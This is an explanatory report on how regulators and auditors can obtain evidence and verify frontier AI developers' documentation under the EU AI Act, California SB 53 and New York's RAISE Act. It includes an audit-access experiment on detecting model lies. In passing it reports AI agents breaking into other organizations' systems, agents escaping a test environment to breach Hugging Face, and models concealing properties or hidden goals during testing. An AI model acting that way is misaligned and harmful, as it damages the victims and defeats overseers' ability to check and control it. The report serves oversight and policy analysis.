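# Checking the regulatory documentation of frontier AI models

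## What developers must document, and who may check it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A single model can write prose, program, read images and work through long tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop these models. Outsiders can use them but see little of how the developer trained them, what the tests found or how well the protections around them work. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that requires developers to document some of this. Developers send some of the documents to a regulator, publish others, and keep many in their own files until an authority asks for them.

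The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers already published safety policies by custom, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The bill made reporting mandatory. Mandatory reports can still be inaccurate, though, and the three laws specify who must write what in far more detail than who checks it.

### How a developer makes a model, and what records remain

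A model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. These numbers start out random. The developer collects text, code, images and other data, filters it, and keeps data manifests, which list what went in and where it came from. In pretraining, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. The software records in run logs which chips ran, for how long, and how large the model's errors were. It also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights, at intervals. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using example answers and people's judgements of which answer is better, until the model behaves like a useful assistant.

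Testing comes next, though in practice it happens alongside the previous step. Staff or outside testers give the model tasks to find out, for example, whether it could help a novice culture a pathogen. Each test produces a record of prompts, outputs and scores, along with the code and settings used. The developer also adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and securing the weights. These produce configuration files, test reports and alert logs. Then someone with authority compares the findings with the company's safety policy and decides whether to release the model, leaving memos, minutes and sign-offs. The records keep growing after release because developers continue to change the model and the software around it.

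The legally required documents are summaries of these records. When a developer reports that training took 2.4×10^25 arithmetic operations, someone has calculated that figure from logs or from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but the reader sees only the figure.

### The European Union: the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which calls developers "providers", sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. All providers have basic documentation duties, and providers of models "with systemic risk", which include frontier models, have more. Systemic risk comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the market and society. The Act presumes a model has it once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations).

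*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider to draw up technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The provider must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, or to a national authority. It must also give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need to understand what the model can and cannot do. In addition, the provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content of the model's training data, using a template from the AI Office. Providers of models with open licences and public weights do not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless the models carry systemic risk.

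The minimum contents of the technical documentation stand in the EU AI Act's *Annex XI*. They include:

- the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters (another word for weights);
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider filtered it;
- the main design choices, with reasons;
- the compute, training time and energy that training took.

The provider of a systemic-risk model must also describe in detail its evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, its adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. All of this is required "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which leaves room to argue about how much detail is enough.

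The EU AI Act's *Article 55* deals mostly with conduct. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission that they have such a model. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a provider to have an outsider confirm its documentation. Article 53 mentions verifiability once, where it lets the Commission prescribe how to measure compute and energy "with a view to allowing for comparable and verifiable documentation", but these are only two of the many items a provider must document.

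These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that went on the EU market on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained in an alert on 3 August 2026.

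### The European Union: the Code of Practice

The Act's requirements are general, and the July 2025 Code of Practice gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, though adherence is not conclusive proof. Providers that don't sign must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that covers most of what Annex XI requires. Boxes beside each item show who may read it. The AI Office may see the training compute to two significant figures, national authorities may see its order of magnitude, and downstream companies may not see it. The Form recommends short answers, with 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind the key choices.

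One entry on the Form, "model authenticity", is for evidence. The signatory supplies, where available, a secure hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes) or the web address of the service. This helps to establish which model the Form describes, but it does not help to verify the other entries. For those, the signatory itself must control the information for quality and integrity, protect it from "unintended alterations", and keep old versions until ten years after release.

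The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds two further documents, for systemic-risk models only. One is the Safety and Security Framework, a standing policy in which the signatory sets out how it will assess systemic risks, what safeguards each level of risk calls for, who is responsible, and what criteria it will use to accept a risk. The signatory chooses those criteria and must justify them.

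The Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model. Its core is a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, and describe every safeguard and its limitations. It must supply the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. For each relevant evaluation, it attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs so that readers can judge the scores for themselves. The signatory draws these samples itself, so their randomness also needs checking. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

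Without being asked, then, the signatory mainly sends the AI Office its argument about its model. It sends the unredacted Framework within five business days of approving it. It sends the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to fifteen business days later if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. Only national security law justifies redactions to the Model Report. The signatory also sends reports of serious incidents without being asked.

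Signatories provide the underlying detail only on request, including the Documentation Form, detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, and their records of key decisions, which they need not gather in one place beforehand. The public always gets the training-data summary, but gets shortened versions of the Framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information from these versions first.

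The Code comes closer than the Act to requiring an outside check. A signatory must pass on available reports from independent external evaluators and security reviewers, and if no such evaluator took part, it must show that one of two exceptions applied. "Independent external" means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaching conclusions free of its control. But these evaluators test the model, and their task does not include confirming that the Model Report as a whole is accurate. The chapter mentions third-party auditors only as an optional part of the company's own governance, "if available".

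### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53, its bill number. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and its duties began on 1 January 2026, the date on the codified text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue, have heavier duties.

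A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes, under ten headings, how it handles catastrophic risk. The headings include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security of unreleased weights, use of third-party assessors, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The law also requires the developer to follow its published framework.

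Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A large developer that used no third-party evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Summaries of risk from internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and stay confidential.

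The statute requires no outside check, so it relies heavily on its ban on false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that breaks the ban faces no fine under it. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the changes in the final version of the bill.

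SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have gone further than SB 53 by requiring third-party safety determinations. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out this difference and describes SB 53 as keeping the claims about catastrophic risk while dropping the means of verifying them. The paper is right about third-party determinations, but it overstates the losses by including civil penalties, which SB 53 has. SB 53 does tell a state agency to consider "external verifiability" every year, but this refers to whether outsiders can tell that a company falls under the law.

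### New York, and the prospect of federal law

The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity", and had already agreed amendments with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

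The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, both statutes define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Both also distinguish large frontier developers from other frontier developers, using the same $500 million revenue threshold according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). New York's attorney general can sue large developers over false statements, a power that Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* described when Hochul first signed the law.

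The differences are in supervision. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write rules under it. According to a summary by the legislative tracker BillTrack50, large developers must file disclosure statements with that office and pay towards its costs, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The office's rules could in principle require more than California does.

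Congress could override both state laws but had not done so as of early December 2026. In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Neither California nor New York requires such outside checks. In September Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state law, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. After the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What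 the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to persist and treated a federal standard as a possibility. Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict.

| Regime | Document | Reader | Outside check required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| EU AI Act | Information for downstream companies | Companies that build on the model | No |
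| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Public | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model Documentation Form | AI Office and national authorities, on request; some items to downstream companies | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Safety and Security Framework | AI Office, unasked; public summary if necessary | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model Report | AI Office, unasked; public summary if necessary | In part: external testing of the model, with two exceptions; no check of the report itself |
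| California SB 53 | Frontier AI framework | Public | No, but it must describe the use of third parties |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report | Public | No, but large developers must state how far third parties took part |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Framework and transparency report | Public | No, as in California |

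### Verification, evaluation and audit

People who write about checking AI use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. Verification means establishing whether a claim is true, using evidence beyond the word of the party that made it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an independent examination of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion.

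Suppose a developer's Model Report gives a score of 34 per cent on an evaluation of laboratory troubleshooting. If an outsider re-marks the model's answers and also gets 34 per cent, they have verified that those answers earn that score. They would need separate evidence to verify that the answers came from the model the public now uses. An auditor would also want to know whether the developer ran all the tests it promised in its framework, and whether the people who approved the release had seen the result.

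Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide an audit into verification and an assessment of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep access to non-public information. They argue that publication alone cannot give outsiders well-founded trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

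### Three ways a document can fail

A document can be false, for example because it gives the wrong compute figure or describes a filter that never existed. It can be incomplete, as when a developer runs eleven evaluations and reports only the eight that went well. It can also be out of date, as when a report from March describes a filter that the developer switched off in June. The EU AI Act explicitly covers the first two problems. When the European Commission formally requests information under *Article 91*, it must state the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. California's ban covers false and misleading statements, but it covers an omission only if the omission makes the rest of the document misleading.

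Each kind of failure has to be detected differently. A checker can find a false statement by comparing it with a record that contradicts it, if the checker has access to that record. An omission doesn't contradict anything in the document, so a checker needs independent knowledge of what should be there, such as a list of every test the developer ran. An out-of-date statement matches the records from when it was written, so a checker has to compare it with the present system. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

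Developers may also write in good faith that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues but does not reveal, and be wrong. Seth and Sankarapu regard this sort of absence claim as the hardest to check, because a model that conceals a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it. They distinguish what satisfies a statute from what an independent party could confirm. They examined seven legal and policy instruments, including Article 55 and SB 53, and found none for which outside verifiers had all the access needed to check its claims. They judged this by the access that developers granted voluntarily in 2024 and 2025, before the AI Office could compel any, so the rating for Europe may already be too pessimistic where the regulator does the checking itself.

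A regulator can demand records by law, and a hired auditor sees what its contract allows. Both start with documents the developer wrote about a system it controls. Which of the three failures could either detect?

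## Obtaining the documents and access to the model

The European Commission can order a developer to hand over records and open its model to testing, but SB 53 gives California's attorney general no such power. Access limits every later check. For example, a checker needs the developer's logs to verify a reported compute figure.

### From a conversation to a fine

The EU's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before making a formal demand, asking about matters such as internal testing and safeguards. The Act sets no fine for providers that disclose little in these talks.

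Formal demands start with Article 91, which in the European Commission's consolidated text lets the Commission request the documentation the provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The additional information matters more for verification because it can include the run logs, raw test transcripts and release memos that the documentation summarizes. The provider's lawyers may send the answers, but the provider remains responsible for wrong or incomplete answers.

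A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Commission wants, and set a deadline. The law doesn't fix the number of days, and a provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. Having to specify the information constrains the Commission, because it must know roughly what exists. It can ask for a list of every evaluation the provider has run on a model since January, but it relies on the provider to compile the list.

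The next step is an evaluation, in which the AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission test the model themselves. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows this if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient for assessing compliance. It also allows an evaluation if the Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

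The requirement that information be insufficient could be hard to meet if a provider answers every question fully but falsely, because nothing would appear to be missing. The Commission could reasonably argue that answers it cannot confirm are insufficient for judging compliance, but Article 92 doesn't define "insufficient", and a provider might contest that reading. For frontier models, the Commission can avoid this dispute by relying on systemic risk instead.

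If the Commission finds a problem, it can request measures. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists three:

- steps to comply with Article 53, on documentation, and Article 54, on appointing a representative in the EU;
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

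The first item omits Article 55, even though that article contains the duties to evaluate models and mitigate their risks. So the Commission apparently has to carry out an evaluation before it can order a specific safeguard. A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and then close the matter.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine for any of these is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article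 101 contains no such tier. A lower maximum would give a developer with damaging records a reason to withhold them and pay the fine.

Fines take time because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the conduct, but each request for documents or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

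### What access the Commission can demand

Black-box access means sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, as any customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the weights and all the internal computations, so the checker can examine these, run the model independently or train it further. A checker may also want material from outside the model, such as training logs, internal emails and staff members' accounts of their work.

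Article 92 mentions access through APIs, which are interfaces for other software, and through further technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, is far more specific. It says that access may include:

- internal access;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it.

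The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and for more. Employee-level access is useful because developers often keep versions of a model without the refusals and filters that customers encounter, and a tester learns little from a refusal about whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline, and it can set minimum speeds and volumes. Without these minimums, a provider could grant access but allow so few queries an hour that a test would take months. The regulation also bars technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

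The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's use of the model. A provider that could read the test questions might work out what the Commission suspected, or train the model to do well on them. But developers log access to catch people stealing weights or misusing a model, so switching logs off removes a security control while outsiders have unusual access. The regulation allows the Commission to require this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation demand.

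Providers have some grounds for resisting. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a provider could argue that the Commission does not need weights for a question it can answer through an API. The list covers access to the model but does not name training data, training logs or interviews with staff. The Commission would probably have to request the logs and data separately as information under Article 91. It could therefore have full access to a finished model and still depend on the provider for an honest record of how it was made.

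### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. These channels could help reveal omissions, since an employee may know about a test that the Model Report leaves out.

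More than 30 companies received requests, according to the news report *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. The requests followed two tracks, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. The Commission did not publish the list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, also declined to name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

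The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but this probably makes no legal difference. Elsewhere in EU law, including the new rules for AI systems described below, the recipient may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 sets a fine for failing to do so.

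The Commission's tone hardened in September, after AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about such attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

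That judgement alone did not meet the first condition for an evaluation, which concerns information gathered under Article 91, not information that companies volunteer, so the Commission first had to make a formal request. Lawyers also dispute the more basic question of whether the Act covers these incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

In November the Commission asked both companies follow-up questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission can check part of the incident count against reports from the victims. It has only the companies' answers for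 incidents that nobody else noticed, unless it obtains the underlying logs.

Uuk's newsletter of 24 November also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organizations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about compute and evaluation results. As far as public reports show, the Commission had only asked questions by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how its terms for access to weights and infrastructure will work in practice.

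### Whether inspectors can examine a model on site

EU officials gained powers of inspection in July 2026, but these powers apply to AI systems and do not directly cover models. An AI system is the product that people use, such as ChatGPT. The models that generate ChatGPT's answers are general-purpose models, which have separate rules.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the powers to the AI Act as Article 75a. During an inspection, officials of the AI Office may enter a company's premises, examine and copy its books and data, question staff, record the answers, and seal rooms and records. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Office may also order a company to retain data and documents, and to provide access to its AI systems and explain them.

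Articles 91 to 93 do not expressly allow the Commission to question staff or to order a company to preserve records. Both powers would help with verification, because an engineer who has to explain a surprising figure in person may reveal more than a reply drafted by lawyers, and the Commission cannot check logs that the company has deleted. Article 75a is also backed by periodic penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply. Article 101 mentions periodic payments but sets no rate.

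The AI Office can use Article 75a only for the systems listed in Article 75(1). These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that made the model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include systems that police, border authorities and banks provide, and some regulated products. The regulation's preamble separately places general-purpose models under Article 88, which gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise them through Articles 91 to 93.

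There may be an indirect route, however, since most frontier developers sell products built on their own models. An inspector legitimately checking whether ChatGPT complies with the rules for AI systems could come across records about the underlying model. Article 75a limits the use of what inspectors collect to "the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the documentation duties in Articles 53 and 55. On that reading, the Commission could use the records to check a Model Report. A company would probably object that the product investigation was a pretext for investigating its model, and it is unclear from the text whether that objection would succeed.

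On-site inspections are also limited to premises in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. Article 75a allows remote inspections, but inspectors still need the company to give them access to its systems.

### What California and New York can compel

SB 53 relies mainly on publication. It has no counterpart to Articles 91 and 92, so it gives no official a right to request raw test results or to run tests on a model. Developers must keep the unredacted texts, so these would at least still exist if a dispute arose.

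The attorney general has to obtain evidence by ordinary legal means. California law allows the attorney general to subpoena records and testimony during an investigation, while the EU rules for models do not mention questioning witnesses. After suing, the state can also use discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. In disputes over software, courts sometimes order a company to show its source code to the other side's experts. But the state needs enough evidence to sue before it can use discovery, whereas the Commission can question 30 companies without accusing any of them.

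SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which could alert the state to a document that has become false, but the definition is narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes it as covering death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk caused by a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting.

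In New York, what the new office at the Department of Financial Services can obtain depends on the rules it writes once the RAISE Act applies. Those rules might require developers to produce records on request or answer regular questions, as banks do for their supervisors. Until the rules exist, it is hard to say what the office can compel developers to provide beyond the disclosure statements.

### Access by contract

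A private auditor cannot compel a developer to provide documents or access to a model. The developer can choose the auditor, the questions, the systems shown and the length of the visit. The auditor's main leverage is to refuse the job or publish an account of the limits.

METR, a research organization that tests frontier models, worked under such terms when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. This was the only external investigation. Researchers in that position may answer the agreed questions well, but they cannot pursue new questions that their findings raise, and readers cannot tell how much any redactions changed the account.

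Developers have legitimate reasons for limiting access. Models contain trade secrets, including designs and training methods that competitors would like to copy. The weights are the product itself, and a copy leaked from an auditor's computer could end up with anyone. Usage data can contain private conversations. Goyal and colleagues point out that even black-box access carries risks. Outsiders have used APIs to work out hidden characteristics of a model, extract text from its training data, train imitations on its answers, and find prompts that get past its safeguards.

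There are several ways to reduce these risks, each with some cost to the checker:

- **Working on site.** The auditor uses the developer's computers, and weights and documents never leave the building. The developer can then see much of what the auditor is doing.
- **Sending the test to the model.** The auditor supplies a program, the developer runs it, and only the results come out. The auditor needs some assurance that the developer ran the program unchanged on the right model.
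- **Embedding evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the company for a longer period with extensive access. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of this kind with a larger body of auditors who have more independence but see less.
- **Redacting the report.** The auditor sees the sensitive details and the public does not. This works best if someone other than the developer decides what counts as sensitive.

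EU law relies more on duties of confidentiality. The European Commission's implementing regulation requires outside experts to protect sensitive information and maintain security protocols, and the Commission must assess their security before appointing them. A provider can also object that an expert does not meet the appointment criteria. In formal proceedings, the Commission can require companies to identify which passages contain business secrets and justify each claim. If a company does not respond, the Commission may treat the passages as non-confidential. The Commission therefore generally sees confidential information and controls who else does, whereas under a contract the developer may withhold it from the checker altogether.

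### How much access, data and compute a checker needs

People who argue over access usually assume that more is better. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by asking how much access helps with different tasks, and whether an auditor with limited access can compensate with more queries or computing power.

They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to reach a conclusion from whatever the auditor can see. They varied the auditor's access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's output alone to its hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts available. Compute was the number of parameters in the probe, with a bigger probe representing an auditor who could do more analysis. They ran each combination 64 times with different random settings and mapped which combinations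 performed equally well. If a combination with little access and much data matched one with more access and less data, an auditor could substitute one resource for the other.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Detect an answer that the model gave to a different input | Detect a lie in a model's reply |
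| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
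| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | One hidden layer, then data |

In the fairness task, each classifier made a yes-or-no decision about a person described by five numbers, one of which marked the person's group. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers with gaps of many sizes, then measured how far the probe's estimates were from the true values. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate each group's average.

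In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the prediction while looking plausible. The probe's score measured how reliably it ranked manipulated responses above honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Giving it the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first 0.05. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had more than the predictions.

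Those gains add up to an average of only about 0.69, so a probe with access to every layer still missed a lot. A checker who can run the model can more simply enter the same query and compare the answers. The Commission's right to ask for weights and hosting infrastructure would allow this if the Commission could establish that it was running the documented model.

For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. The models had classified statements as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input was the question and the reply, without the instructions.

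Access to only the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Data could replace some of that access. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, a probe scored 0.90 on average, close to the 0.92 it reached with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. One hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts together gave 0.98. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The trade-off also depended on the model. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, and for Mistral's model extra data could fully make up for missing hidden layers. A law that set one level of access for all models would therefore require too much access in some cases and too little in others.

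The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, the scores for two models fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. More training data often made performance on new kinds of lies worse, and more access also made it worse for some kinds, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the original lies. A regulator looking for deception that nobody has described before should not rely much on the score of 0.98.

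The experiment was also limited in scope. Two of the three tasks used classifiers with five inputs and three small hidden layers, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. The third used much larger language models, but it tested only one kind of audit and used replies from a benchmark, many of them lies the models had been instructed to tell. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to training data, internal documents or logs, although they suggest extending the method to these. The Commission therefore can't use their exact figures to decide how many queries or layers to demand.

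The fairness and manipulation results are more useful as a general guide because the reasons behind them don't depend on the model's size. An auditor can check a claim about average outputs with black-box access and enough queries. But an auditor who sees only a plausible prediction and can't run the model independently can't detect a substituted answer, no matter how many queries they make.

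## Turning a document into claims that can be tested

Nobody can verify a Model Report as a whole, because it mixes measurements, descriptions and argument, and some parts may be true while others are false. A checker therefore starts by splitting it into single claims. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes an AI system for answering questions about financial documents, warns that a checker judging a text as one unit can miss an unsupported figure in a well-supported narrative, and the same applies to a Model Report.

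### Splitting up a passage

Suppose the Model Report for an invented model called Heron contains this paragraph:

> We trained Heron with 2.4×10^25 FLOP. Before release, an outside team tested whether it could help a novice culture a pathogen. Heron scored 34 per cent on our laboratory-troubleshooting evaluation, below the 50 per cent threshold for our next risk tier. A filter screens every request for biological-weapons content. We found no sign that Heron hides its abilities, and we consider the risk acceptable.

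These five sentences contain at least nine claims. The sentence about the outside team makes three: that the test took place, that the testers were independent, and that they tested before release. It also implies that they tested the version the developer later released. The paragraph never states this, so the checker should add it to the list.

Most of the claims fall into five kinds, which need different evidence.

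| Kind of claim | Example | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Training took 2.4×10^25 FLOP | Run logs that agree with the number of chips and the hours they ran | Logs of training that the total leaves out | Training records, ideally some from an outside supplier |
| Event | An outside team tested Heron before release | The team's own dated report, naming the version | Access logs showing that the team started after release | Documents, access logs and the testers themselves |
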